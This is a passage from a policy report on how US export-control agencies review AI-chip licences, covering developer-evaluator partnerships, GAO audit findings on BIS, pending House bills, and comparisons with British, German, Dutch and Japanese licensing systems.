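The best argument for partnership is that it gives evaluators information they cannot get any other way. METR could not have measured progress inside Anthropic from the models on sale, because some of the evidence concerned models that nobody outside the company could use. Developers also have staff and computers that an institute lacks. In June Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators and to give them significant computing power. Under IFP's formula, CAISI's $15 million budget would have covered only about $1 million of computing.

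Evaluators that work with developers have also reported findings the developers might have preferred not to hear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish the review two weeks before the company's shares went on sale. UK AISI's discoveries in the system cards are further evidence that a partner can find and report real faults.

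One argument against relying on partnership is that a developer can limit an outside evaluator's access or drop the evaluator altogether, as the Associated Press points out. An institute that needs the next model may therefore hesitate to embarrass the developer. It may also struggle to repeat a test without the developer's help if the developer provides the computers and some of the staff. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

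Good evidence shows that developers control access and publication, but none of these cases shows an evaluator softening a finding to please a developer. Such softening would be hard to detect, because the public does not see the first drafts of reports or the evaluations that developers declined. The Commission's powers may eventually allow a comparison between voluntary and compulsory testing, but they are only four months old.

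The White House stopped publication at CAISI and removed a director, while OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and funding, but critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Legal power over developers would not remove that risk, because the same government would hold it.

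An institute can keep the benefits of partnership while reducing its dependence on developers by paying for its own computing, writing some of its tests without them, and working with enough companies that it could continue if one withdrew. CAISI can also practise its methods on models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, before applying them to closed models. No company can withdraw access to public weights.

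BIS could use this work without building a second testing institute. It could agree with CAISI to request a written comparison of what a model adds to those already available before restricting it. In the Fable 5 case, Lutnick would then have had an independent assessment before he signed the letter.

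## Getting technical advice into the licensing decision

Technical staff at the reviewing agencies have a formal way to object to an ordinary licence application, which they did not have for the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. But GAO's 2025 audit found that reviewers may lack information that BIS holds, and that BIS may later remove conditions they proposed.

### What reviewers could not see

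BIS processes applications in an unclassified system called CUESS, then sends them to the reviewing agencies through USXPORTS, a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department. It shares supporting documents in other ways. GAO described four systems:

| System | What BIS uses it for | Could reviewing agencies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| CUESS | Processing applications inside BIS | Only at times, such as during the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages |
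| USXPORTS | Sending applications to the agencies and receiving their recommendations | Yes |
| Classified website | Storing reports and other documents created since 2016 | On request, if BIS approved |
| Classified email | Sending documents before meetings on disputed applications | Yes |

BIS keeps its Bona Fides Information Reports on a website. The reports assess the risk that a foreign party will misuse an item or divert it to someone else. Only a limited number of staff at the Defense and Energy Departments could open the website, and getting access for more people took time. BIS also did not upload the reports to USXPORTS. As a result, Energy officials did not always know that a report existed or had been requested, so they had no reason to look for it.

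Suppose a company applies to send H200s to a data-centre operator, and a BIS report links the operator to a military supplier. A Defense Department engineer who cannot access the report sees only the chip's specifications and the applicant's description of the operator. The engineer could calculate the cluster's performance correctly and still recommend approval, because they don't know about the operator's link to the military supplier.

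Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial to get more information. A denial recommendation starts the dispute process, and BIS then sends documents to all the agencies. The agency has to cite a statute and a regulation to support a denial it may not want. The exporter waits longer, and the record shows a disagreement even if the agency only needed more information.

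This also adds to the work of the Operating Committee, which already had trouble with its caseload. In January 2024 Eileen Albanese, a senior BIS official, said that disputes over chip applications had overwhelmed the committee, which was not designed for so many cases, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says*. She blamed the complexity of the October 2023 chip rules, which the other agencies needed time to understand, and said BIS had dealt with most of the problems. GAO did not count how often agencies recommended denial to obtain information. If they did so on 1% of 30,500 applications, the committee would receive about six extra cases a week.

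The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the relevant agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted that no single system met the reviewers' needs. The evidence that reviewers lacked information is strong, because officials from all three departments described the same problem and BIS largely agreed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not identify a licence that BIS wrongly approved because of the missing information.

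### Seven licences with missing conditions

Defense officials gave GAO seven licences and said BIS had removed one or more conditions from each after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The recipients were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere.

| Licences | BIS's explanation |
|---|---|
| 3 | It removed conditions that repeated assurances the exporter had given |
| 2 | It removed conditions on items or uses that the exporter had not requested or that did not apply to the transaction |
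| 2 | It ultimately imposed conditions |

For the five licences where it acknowledged removing conditions, BIS relied on a November 2014 memorandum to the reviewing agencies. Conditions that merely restated the regulations had confused some exporters, so BIS created a standard opening statement for every licence and told reviewers they no longer needed to add such conditions.

The Defense Department replied that the memorandum did not let BIS remove a condition without consulting the agency that had recommended it. Its officials said the leaders of both organisations had discussed the memorandum and agreed on this. They also called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said it was unclear whether the reviewing agencies had ever accepted its instructions. Officials at State and Energy agreed that BIS's guidance had led to misinterpretation.

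BIS's explanations are plausible. A condition on an item that nobody is exporting achieves nothing, and exporters may overlook an important restriction among several redundant ones. But deciding that a condition is redundant can take technical knowledge. An assurance that a buyer will "limit remote access" could be much weaker than a condition that names the permitted users and requires the operator to keep logs. GAO did not publish the wording of the seven sets of conditions, so outsiders cannot judge whether BIS removed anything important.

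Defense officials discovered the seven removals by chance, while searching old licences for precedents to use in new reviews. There may be others. The removals could also affect new reviews, because a reviewer who finds no restriction in an old licence may conclude that the earlier experts saw no need for one.

In 2023 BIS agreed to stop removing conditions that conflicted with the memorandum and to send such cases to the dispute process instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, because the seven applications had already been through that process when BIS removed the conditions.

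### Specialist officers or political leaders

Licensing officers and their counterparts in other departments settle most applications without involving a political appointee. Disputed cases go first to the Operating Committee. The Commerce Secretary appoints its chair, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency have non-voting members on it. Above it, an assistant secretary of commerce chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The Commerce Secretary chairs the Export Administration Review Board and votes on it with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

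As GAO describes this sequence, the under secretary who runs BIS has no separate vote or veto. The export regulations give the under secretary a formal role later, when an applicant appeals a denial. The under secretary may then consider the staff's recommendations but does not have to follow them.

Before that point, the under secretary's influence comes from managing the bureau, which includes setting priorities for licensing officers and deciding which applications get attention first. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites press reports that BIS had paused licensing in 2025. If BIS holds an application without referring it, the other departments have no recommendation to make and no decision to appeal.

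Specialist officers are better placed to decide technical questions, such as whether two data centres can train one model together. They handle many similar applications and can treat them consistently. They are also less exposed to lobbying than a minister or an under secretary, though they may hope for a job with an applicant.

A licensing decision involves questions that engineers have no special authority to answer, such as how to weigh a small military risk against an ally's goodwill or a company's lost sales. Voters can hold elected leaders responsible for that choice. Specialists may also give too much weight to the risks they understand best.

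The advocacy group FDD Action wants to limit leaders' discretion by putting more controls into law. Its *Action Alert* (2026) argues that controls based only on executive action are vulnerable to waivers and political bargaining. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues in a statement published by the committee's Democrats that Congress should not write overly detailed technological requirements, because it created BIS to combine the expertise of four agencies. Meeks has the better argument on chip thresholds, which can go out of date faster than Congress can amend them. However, his approach depends on BIS using that expertise, and he also describes the bureau as dysfunctional.

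An agency can have specialists write the technical finding and leaders decide what to do about it. A leader could then approve an export that the specialists consider risky, but could not change their estimate of the risk. If the leader also had to record a reason, an auditor could later tell whether the leader had accepted the risk or never heard about it.

### Shared files and agreed conditions

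BIS told GAO about two improvements it could make. One would let documents pass from CUESS into USXPORTS, and the other would create a portal for classified information that every reviewer could open. The transfer alone would leave out the classified background reports because CUESS is unclassified, so reviewers would still need the portal or easier access to the existing website.

As a smaller change in the meantime, BIS could add a line to each USXPORTS file stating whether a background report exists or whether someone has requested one. Reviewers would then know to ask for the report during their 30 days, without recommending denial. BIS could also approve website access for every reviewer who handles chip applications before the next application arrives.

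Larger changes need money. BIS requested $3.5 million for fiscal 2025 to begin modernising its systems, but Congress funded the bureau that year at the 2024 level. The BIS IT Modernization Act, introduced by Democratic Representative Jason Crow, would go much further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 39 to 5 in April 2026.

In June, Crow offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, 2026). It would authorise $25 million a year from BIS's appropriations for fiscal 2026 to 2029. Fiscal 2026 is over, so up to $75 million remains. The annual amount is about 11% of the bureau's 2026 budget of $235 million, so without a larger budget the new systems would compete with salaries for funding.

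Crow's text requires BIS to modernise its systems ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that it replace them with a unified one and expand data sharing with other agencies. BIS could therefore comply by buying better case-management software without giving Energy Department reviewers access to any more reports. The text also applies only to BIS, but BIS officials told GAO that the Defense Department would be responsible for adding information-sharing functions to USXPORTS. Congress could fix this by requiring both BIS and the Defense Department to give reviewers access by a fixed date.

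Settling the dispute over conditions would take more than better software. GAO recommended that BIS consult the agencies before changing a condition and agree written guidance with them. The guidance should explain when an exporter's assurance is sufficient and when the licence should repeat it as a condition, and should name the person at each agency who can approve a change of wording. BIS could then set its system to block any licence whose conditions differ from those the Operating Committee agreed, until that person signs off. Commerce accepted these recommendations but, as with the workforce plan, does not intend to respond further.

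### The House bills on disputes and rules

The chair of the Operating Committee normally decides alone, although the law allows majority votes on a few subjects, such as commercial communications satellites. The House of Representatives' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026), proposed by Rich McCormick, a Republican, would require majority votes on those subjects and extend them to Russia and countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, which include China. The chair would decide only if there was no majority.

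Suppose that Commerce, Defense, Energy and State each have one vote, and that the chair and Commerce want to approve an H200 export to China:

| Departments that want denial | Result if the chair decides | Result under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| One | Approval | Approval, by 3 votes to 1 |
| Two | Approval | Approval, because the chair breaks the tie |
| Three | Approval | Denial, by 3 votes to 1 |

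The bill would change the result only when all three reviewing agencies oppose the chair. They can already appeal, but under the bill their objection would prevail at the first stage. This would make it harder to ignore advice that all three share, but would do little for an expert whose department objects alone. It would also not help reviewers who vote without seeing the background report.

The *Interagency Coordination in Export Controls Act of 2026*, a House bill by the Republican James Baird, concerns rules rather than individual licences. The Secretary of State, Defense or Energy could propose a new export rule to the Review Board, which would have to vote within 30 days. The Board could take another 30 days if a member needed more information and the proposer agreed. If a simple majority accepted the proposal, Commerce would have to begin writing the rule. The bill would also require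 the State Department to review how China's military uses civilian technology.

In *Congressman Baird's Legislation to Increase Interagency Collaboration on Export Decisions*, a statement from his office, Jim Baird argues that export controls affect defence, diplomacy and energy. Under Baird's bill, a Defense Department engineer who noticed that a chip threshold was out of date would have a way to pursue a change even if BIS was reluctant to make it. The danger is that four cabinet secretaries might vote on a threshold before BIS's engineers had tested it, though Commerce would still have time to analyse it while drafting the rule.

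The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved McCormick's bill by 44 votes to 0 and Baird's by 25 to 19. The committee's published summary does not include reasons or a breakdown of the votes by party. The vote on Baird's bill may have followed party lines, since a Democrat's amendment to another bill failed by 19 votes to 25 the same day. Meeks complained that the committee had advanced some technically complex measures without enough expert advice or public testimony from Kessler, but he did not say which ones.

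The contents of the bills suggest another explanation. McCormick's bill changes a voting procedure, and the House had passed a similar bill by voice vote in March 2024 (BillSponsor, *House Bill 6602*). Baird's bill would let other departments force Commerce to start making rules, which is a much larger transfer of power.

Two other bills approved that day would affect whether advice arrives in time. Michael McCaul's H.R. 8284, which would also reform BIS's advisory committees, would require interagency review of "is informed" letters. BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without publishing a rule. The requirement might have given other departments' engineers a say on the Anthropic order, depending on how Congress defined the letters. Meeks's H.R. 8289, which passed 44 to 0, would require BIS to review applications within 90 days. A firmer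 deadline would help exporters but could lead BIS to cut short a difficult technical review.

McCormick and Baird also offered their proposals as amendments to the defence bill in June. Under the U.S. House text of Baird's amendment, the new power to propose rules would expire after three years, which might reassure some opponents. Like the STRENGTH Act, all these bills face a deadline of 3 January 2027.

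### What software can do for reviewers

Crow's original bill said that BIS should be able to add AI and machine learning to its systems over time, according to congress.wiki. His June version instead mentions advanced analytics and "decision-making capabilities", and one of its aims is to reduce manual review. It also says that BIS should reassess its staffing as it modernises and consult Congress on whether it needs more or fewer people.

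BIS already screens applications against internal watch lists, and it told GAO that it had made incremental improvements to its licensing database. GAO did not report how much time these steps saved, and BIS's workload measures do not include hours.

Software is most promising for sorting. It can check that a form is complete, match names against lists, calculate a chip's total processing performance and find similar past applications. An officer can check each result quickly, but a tool could still misread a datasheet, for example by overlooking sparsity.

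The earlier staffing example, with 30,500 applications a year, shows how much time sorting could save. Suppose a tool sends 90% of routine applications to a fast track, where an officer spends one hour on each instead of three. Suppose it also mistakenly sends 8% of intermediate and 4% of hard applications there.

| Type of application | Total | Fast track | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 24,400 | 21,960 | 2,440 |
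| Intermediate | 4,575 | 366 | 4,209 |
| Hard | 1,525 | 61 | 1,464 |
| All | 30,500 | 22,387 | 8,113 |

The tool saves 43,920 hours on routine applications, the work of about 29 reviewers. But it also puts 61 hard applications on the fast track, where each gets one hour of review instead of 60. The agency could look for these mistakes by giving a random 5% of fast-track applications a full three-hour review. This would take the time of about two reviewers and find around three of the 61 hard applications, which would be enough to show that the tool makes mistakes but would leave most of them undetected.

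The errors would probably also be systematic. A tool that worked only in CUESS could not access the classified background reports, so it might classify a military supplier with a clean public record as a routine customer. Adding AI before fixing the information gap could therefore speed up some of the worst decisions.

On hard applications, software can prepare the material while a specialist makes the judgement. If software saved 10 of the 60 hours by tracing owners and collecting precedents, the agency would gain 15,250 hours a year, equal to the work of about 10 reviewers. The specialist would still have to decide whether a cloud operator could keep out a military customer, or whether two data centres should be treated as one. An AI model may answer such questions well, but the agency often cannot check the answers because it may never learn what the buyer did with the chips.

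An agency should first test an AI tool on closed applications, with the final decisions hidden, and have specialists review the same files independently. It should count the dangerous cases the tool missed and the time people spent checking its work. It should run the tool on secure government computers, because applications are confidential and the company that supplies the AI may have a stake in chip exports.

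A good tool could free much of the time officers spend on routine work, but the agency would still need specialists for most of the work on hard applications.

### Tracing an expert's objection

An auditor or manager can take a sample of closed applications and ask:

1. Did the expert put the objection in writing before the agency's 30 days ran out?
2. Had the expert seen the background report and the buyer's documents?
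3. Does the agency's formal recommendation contain the objection, or did a manager weaken or remove it?
4. If the agencies disagreed, did the expert's own wording reach the person or committee that decided?
5. Did that person or committee record a reason for accepting or rejecting it?
6. Do the conditions on the issued licence match the agreed ones word for word, and if not, who approved the change?
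7. Did anyone tell the expert the outcome while there was still time to appeal?

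## How Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan organise technical review

In the United States, an engineer's advice may have to pass between departments before it reaches the person deciding on a licence. Britain has a joint unit of officials from three departments, while Germany relies on a specialised agency. The Netherlands divides the work between its customs service and its foreign ministry. Japan's economy ministry decides on licences, but exporters do much of the technical preparation with help from an industry-supported centre.

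### Britain's joint unit

The Export Control Joint Unit licenses both military and dual-use exports. It combines staff from the trade department (now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade), the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Its most common licence is the standard individual export licence, which lets one exporter send a set quantity of named items to a named recipient. HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out the main steps:

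1. The exporter submits technical specifications, names the user and describes the intended use.
2. The trade department sorts the application, and its Licensing Intelligence Team makes additional checks.
3. The Technical Assessment Unit, a team of scientists and engineers, checks which control-list entry covers the item.
4. The Licensing Unit reviews the file and consults the advisory departments.
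5. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss the case.
6. The trade department issues or refuses the licence. The trade secretary is legally responsible for the decision.

Suppose a company wants to export encrypted network equipment. Equipment and software for information security accounted for 1,089 permanent licences in 2025, more than any other non-military category. The Technical Assessment Unit identifies the control entry, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on information security, advises on the technology. The Ministry of Defence considers whether an enemy could use the equipment against British or allied forces. The Foreign Office considers human rights and international law, and works with the Ministry of Defence to assess whether the buyer might pass the equipment on. For chemical and nuclear items, the energy department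 also advises.

Much of this expertise stays outside the joint unit. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence each keep a small team in the unit, which draws on specialists elsewhere in its own department. According to a Ministry of Defence job advert, for example, the ministry's team leader in the unit works with its weapons specialists and intelligence officers. The engineers who classify items, however, belong to the unit itself.

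In 2025 those engineers and their colleagues found that 2,865 of 15,010 standard applications, or 19%, needed no licence. But an item that is not on the control list can still need one if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in some countries, to military use. The engineers then have to compare the item's specifications with the list and also consider what a particular buyer could do with it.

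The unit refused 508 standard licences in 2025 and cited the risk of diversion in 437 cases, far more often than any other reason. Deciding whether a buyer will divert an item depends heavily on intelligence, though an engineer can help by judging whether the order suits the buyer's stated purpose.

Britain has no system for checking exported items after they arrive. Trade minister Chris Bryant defended this to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls (*Oral evidence*, 2026), saying that the government has little power once an item has gone and that he would rather spend the money on assessment before export. But without such checks, reviewers seldom learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

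### Finding engineers for the British unit

In 2021 the Technical Assessment Unit was supposed to have 13 technical officers, but it had only eight trained ones because three posts were vacant and two people were still in training. Nick Radiven of Prospect, a union that represents the unit's staff, gave these figures in the Committees on Arms Export Controls' *Oral evidence* (2021). He said engineers and scientists were hard to recruit and often left after a short time. Technical officers had also largely stopped joining inspectors on visits to exporters because there were too few of them.

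Andrew Kinniburgh of Make UK Defence, which represents about 300 companies, told the same hearing that exporters tended to deal with either someone with 20 years' experience or someone who had just finished training. He argued that officials who did not understand a technology could only say yes or no, when a subtler answer might be possible. Both witnesses had an interest in the matter, as Radiven wanted more staff and Kinniburgh wanted faster licences, but they described the same shortage from opposite sides of the licensing process.

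In its January 2023 reply to MPs, *First Joint Report of the Committees on Arms Export Controls Session 2022-23* (HM Government, 2023), the government partly agreed, accepting that some specialists were hard to recruit. It said it had hired people from industry and the military and was expanding in Darlington, in north-east England, to reach more candidates. After recruiting more technical officers in 2024, it considered the shortages of 2022 and 2023 resolved.

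HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the end of that year:

| Department | Posts in the joint unit | People in post | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 129 | 120 | 9 |
| Foreign Office | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Defence | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 157 | 145 | 12 |

The trade department's posts include inspectors, data staff and a temporary team building a new computer system, so the table does not show how many engineers there were. Defence had the worst shortage, with three of its ten posts empty. The 2025 annual report gives no staffing figures in its description of the unit, although MPs had asked in 2022 for every report to break down staff by grade, post and department, so Parliament cannot use the report to check whether Defence has filled those posts.

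The unit recruits people with a general scientific background and trains them in export control. Government Recruitment Service's *Technical adviser in technical assessment unit (tau), export control and sanctions directorate* specifies a background in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or cyber-security and an ability to learn quickly. In January 2022, Government Science and Engineering's *Technical Advisers at the Export Control Joint Unit* advertised the posts at Higher Executive Officer, a junior management grade, with a substantial pay supplement for specialists. Licensing officers need less technical knowledge. A Department for Business and Trade advert offers them £29,699 and encourages, but does not require, a scientific background.

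Pay could make it difficult to attract AI specialists, even those willing to work in government. The Government Recruitment Service's *Head of Technical Delivery* (2025) offered up to £74,227 for a senior post in the joint unit, including a £5,899 specialist allowance. That is about half the top salary that UK AISI, the government's AI testing institute, advertised the same year.

### How long British decisions take

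The joint unit aims to complete 70% of standard applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. In 2024 it processed 15,464 applications and reported completing 60% within 20 working days, up from 52% in 2023. However, these completion rates cover only SPIRE, its old computer system. The unit was already moving applications to a new system, LITE, where it was slower.

The table uses the 2025 annual report and, for the latest quarter, the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The last row gives an approximate combined rate, calculated from the total cases on both systems.

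| Completed within 20 working days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 52% | 60% | 51% | 55% |
| New system | 38% | 47% | 53% | 66% |
| Both systems | 51% | 56% | 53% | 65% |

On the combined figures, performance improved in 2024, slipped in 2025 and then recovered to within five percentage points of the target. But the two systems measure time differently, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Export licensing statistics*. Both leave out days spent waiting for the exporter. The old system counts from the date the unit receives an application, while the new one restarts the count when the exporter amends the application.

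Suppose an exporter amends an application after 15 working days, and the unit decides 10 working days later without ever having to wait for information. The old system would record 25 days, which misses the target, while the new system would record 10. The combined rate therefore makes recent performance look somewhat better than it would under the old method. The rise from 53% to 66% on the new system is stronger evidence of improvement, because both figures use the same method.

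The 60-day target has proved harder to meet. The unit introduced it in 2013 and has met it only in 2014 and 2016. In 2024 the unit cut the number of cases more than 60 days old by over 450, but finishing so many late cases helped to lower the share completed on time.

The government attributes the delays mainly to harder cases, since the number of applications has stayed fairly steady. Sanctions on Russia, conflict in the Middle East and closer checks on emerging technology have added work. This fits the earlier staffing example, in which a larger share of hard applications greatly increased the number of reviewers needed. Reviewers also had to spend time advising the developers of the new computer system while processing applications.

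Besides technical staffing, exporters have complained about delays and unclear responsibility. The Engineering and Machinery Alliance, a manufacturers' group, told MPs that some firms had waited up to six months for licences to export to the EU after Brexit, The Independent reported. The group gave the official target as two weeks, but the target is 20 working days, or about four weeks. Putting officials in a joint unit had evidently not made it clear who was responsible for an application. In 2021 Kinniburgh said that applications passed through four departments without a clear owner, and that companies could not see which one was holding them up.

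He also objected that the government had encouraged companies to bid for work in Turkey and then failed to license the exports. At the time, the trade department both promoted and licensed defence exports. Alexander (2025), in *Arms Trade*, told Parliament that export promotion would move to the Ministry of Defence, while the trade department would continue to lead the joint unit. The move separates promotion from the final decision, but the ministry also advises on licences. Its engineers will need to record their advice independently of the officials who want the sale.

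The unit has started assessing similar complex applications in batches, and one advisory team is testing a tool that sorts cases automatically. In June 2026 the government let exporters send certain dual-use goods to more low-risk destinations, including South Korea and Singapore, under a general licence, so they don't have to apply for each export separately.

The trade and defence departments also plan to review their licensing processes. In July 2026 ministers were still drafting the terms and had not decided whether the review would cover AI and quantum technology. If it does, it could examine whether the Technical Assessment Unit has enough people who understand data centres and model training.

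### Germany's specialised agency

Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), an agency of the economy ministry, licenses dual-use goods and most military equipment. The ministry itself handles licences for weapons of war, such as tanks and missiles.

BAFA employs its own engineers and natural scientists. An exporter unsure whether the control list covers a machine can send BAFA the specifications and ask for a written opinion. If the machine needs a licence, BAFA also considers the buyer and the intended use. It refers politically sensitive cases to the economy ministry, which consults the Foreign Office and other departments. The most important cases can reach the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee that the chancellor chairs.

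The main strength of this model is that engineers can spend their careers in an agency that handles enough cases for them to specialise, for example mainly in machine tools or electronics. The model also keeps routine technical decisions at some distance from ministers, who can still take over cases that raise foreign policy questions.

Review by an agency can still be slow. German exporters have long complained about waiting times, and in 2023 the government introduced more general licences to free reviewers for difficult cases. BAFA also runs large energy subsidy programmes, so its total headcount is a poor measure of its capacity to review exports.

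The British government compared its system with those of Germany, the United States, France and Sweden, and told MPs in 2023 that it had found no evidence that theirs were substantially more effective or efficient. It gave no figures to support this. Unlike Britain, Germany checks some exports after delivery. Bryant put the number at seven or eight a year, which is enough to expose an occasional false promise but too few to measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

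### The Netherlands and ASML

Technical knowledge in the Dutch system is spread across several bodies. Exporters apply to the Central Import and Export Office, part of the customs service in Groningen. It processes applications on behalf of the minister responsible for foreign trade. The foreign ministry sets the policy and handles sensitive cases, and a joint team from the civilian and military intelligence services can provide information about weapons programmes and buyers.

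This small system has to control exports of some of the world's most important chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the government has not allowed it to ship them to China. In September 2023 the government also began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology that can still make powerful chips. It added two more models a year later.

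The Dutch rules rely partly on overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine places one layer of a chip's pattern on top of another. The 2023 control covered certain machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, and the 2024 change raised the limit to 2.4. A reviewer has to know how the manufacturer measured the overlay error and whether an upgrade could reduce it after delivery. Spare parts and maintenance also matter because they can keep an older machine productive for years.

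The Dutch government has lithography experts close by, but many of them work for ASML, its suppliers or research organisations that collaborate with it. TNO, the national applied research organisation, knows lithography well but has worked with ASML for many years. The government can ask ASML how a machine works, but it needs independent engineers to judge whether the company's proposed limits would prevent misuse. A few permanent lithography specialists would probably be enough, since there are few companies and machine types.

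### Japan's ministry and CISTEC

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) decides on dual-use export licences. Before applying, an exporter must work out whether the control list covers its product. For a chipmaking machine, the company's engineers can fill in a form that lists each regulatory limit beside the machine's specifications. METI then checks the technical evidence, the buyer and the intended use. Its regional offices handle some simpler applications.

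The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC) helps companies prepare for licensing but cannot issue licences. Industry set up this private non-profit in 1989, after a scandal over Toshiba Machine's sale of advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union. CISTEC publishes the forms, advises on classification, and trains and examines export-control staff. Specialists from its member companies also discuss proposed rules and send their views to METI.

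CISTEC is valuable because it spreads knowledge of the rules among the people who design the products, so METI can concentrate on checking their work and assessing buyers. When Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, companies could turn to CISTEC, which was already established, for help.

The weakness is that METI may come to depend on the companies it regulates. Its reviewers need enough knowledge to notice a misleading test result or a missing specification. Japanese ministries tend to move career officials between jobs every few years, which makes it hard to build that knowledge. METI could reduce this risk by keeping some engineers in licensing for longer and having them test a sample of exporters' classifications.

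British figures give an idea of how much time such a centre could save. If better advice to exporters had prevented half of the 2,865 applications that needed no licence in 2025, and each took three hours to process, the joint unit would have saved about 4,300 hours, a year's work for nearly three reviewers. The saving might be smaller, because some companies apply to get an official answer even when they suspect they do not need a licence.

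### Comparing the four systems

| | Britain | Germany | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Trade secretary, through the joint unit | BAFA, or the economy ministry for weapons of war | Minister for foreign trade, through customs | METI |
| Where the engineers sit | Technical Assessment Unit, with specialists in other departments | Mainly in BAFA | Spread across government and outside research bodies | METI, exporters and CISTEC |
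| Staff | 157 posts at the end of 2024, many of them not technical | Unknown for licensing alone | Unknown | Unknown for licensing alone |
| Caseload | 15,010 standard applications in 2025 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Time limit | Targets of 20 and 60 working days | No fixed limit, but applicants can generally sue after three months without a decision | Normally eight weeks, which the authority can extend | Normally 90 days |
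| When the clock starts | On receipt, or at the latest amendment in the new system | On application, for the right to sue | On receipt | When METI accepts the application |

These time limits do not show which country is fastest, because Britain's are targets while the Dutch limit comes from general administrative law. An authority that accepts only complete applications can also appear quicker than one that counts from the day it receives the first form.

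Caseloads are just as hard to compare. Britain's standard applications include those for military equipment, most of which the State Department licenses in the United States. One open licence can cover many shipments, so a country that uses open licences widely will have fewer applications for the same trade.

Britain's 2024 applications come to about 98 for each of its 157 posts, compared with 174 per post at the US Export Administration. But the British staff count includes Foreign Office and defence advisers, while the American count leaves out reviewers in other departments. The British unit also answered about 10,000 enquiries about buyers that year, which do not count as applications.

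A country building a new system should probably keep its classification engineers together, as Britain and Germany do, because the same skills apply to many products. Weapons and intelligence specialists can stay in their own departments if each department names a person who must answer within a fixed time. A centre like CISTEC could train exporters, provided that government engineers still check their classifications.

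To find out which system works best, governments could each give their reviewers the same fictional licence applications, including one for a shipment of AI chips and one for a lithography machine. They could then compare how many hours the reviews took, which risks the reviewers noticed and whether the final decisions took account of those risks.

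## Did staff losses slow US licensing in 2025 and 2026?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lost about a fifth of its staff after 2024, and exporters complained of ever longer waits for licences. The departures probably lengthened some of those waits, but the average processing time had already jumped in 2024, before most of the staff left. In 2025 the bureau's leaders also held back applications that extra reviewers could not have released.

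### What the usual measures miss

The usual performance measures do not show whether an agency is slow because it has too few reviewers or because finished reviews are waiting for a senior official's approval.

| Measure | How it can mislead | What else to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | Leaves out applications that are still waiting | The median, and the age of every open application |
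| Applications processed | Falls when companies apply less | Applications received |
| Applications pending | Does not show why they are waiting | The stage each one has reached |
| Disputes between agencies | Can fall because reviewers stop objecting or committees stop meeting | Dates of meetings and the age of open disputes |
| Wrong approvals | The agency discovers only a few, often years later | Results of checks on a random sample of exports |

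The average is the easiest to misread. Suppose an agency receives 1,200 applications in a year, decides 1,080 of them in 40 days each and holds the other 120 indefinitely. Its average is 40 days, because it counts only finished applications. The next year it receives another 1,200, decides them all in 40 days and also clears the 120 old ones, which have waited 540 days on average:

(1,200 × 40 + 120 × 540) ÷ 1,320 ≈ 85 days

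The average more than doubles in the year the agency improves.

The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, Gregory Meeks's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on the 90-day limit, would provide better measures. Every quarter, BIS would have to tell Congress how many applications were on hold, how many were with another department, and how many a licensing officer had already signed off. A large number that no officer had picked up would suggest a staff shortage, while a large number already signed off would suggest a delay higher up. BIS would also report median times by country and control-list entry, and explain why applications had stayed open for 90 days or more. GAO would audit the process.

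The bill's deadline is less binding than its reporting duties. As introduced, it says the Commerce Secretary "should" decide within 90 days, but requires only an explanation of the delay to the applicant after 120 days. Wanting better figures from BIS does not have to mean blaming it for the delays. The bill's Republican co-sponsor, Darrell Issa, praised the bureau's efforts to streamline its rules in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*.

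### Who left

The fullest account of the departures is an April 2026 Bloomberg article, reprinted by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It uses Office of Personnel Management figures to report that BIS's staff had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. This fits GAO's audit, which implies that BIS had 533 employees at the end of fiscal 2024.

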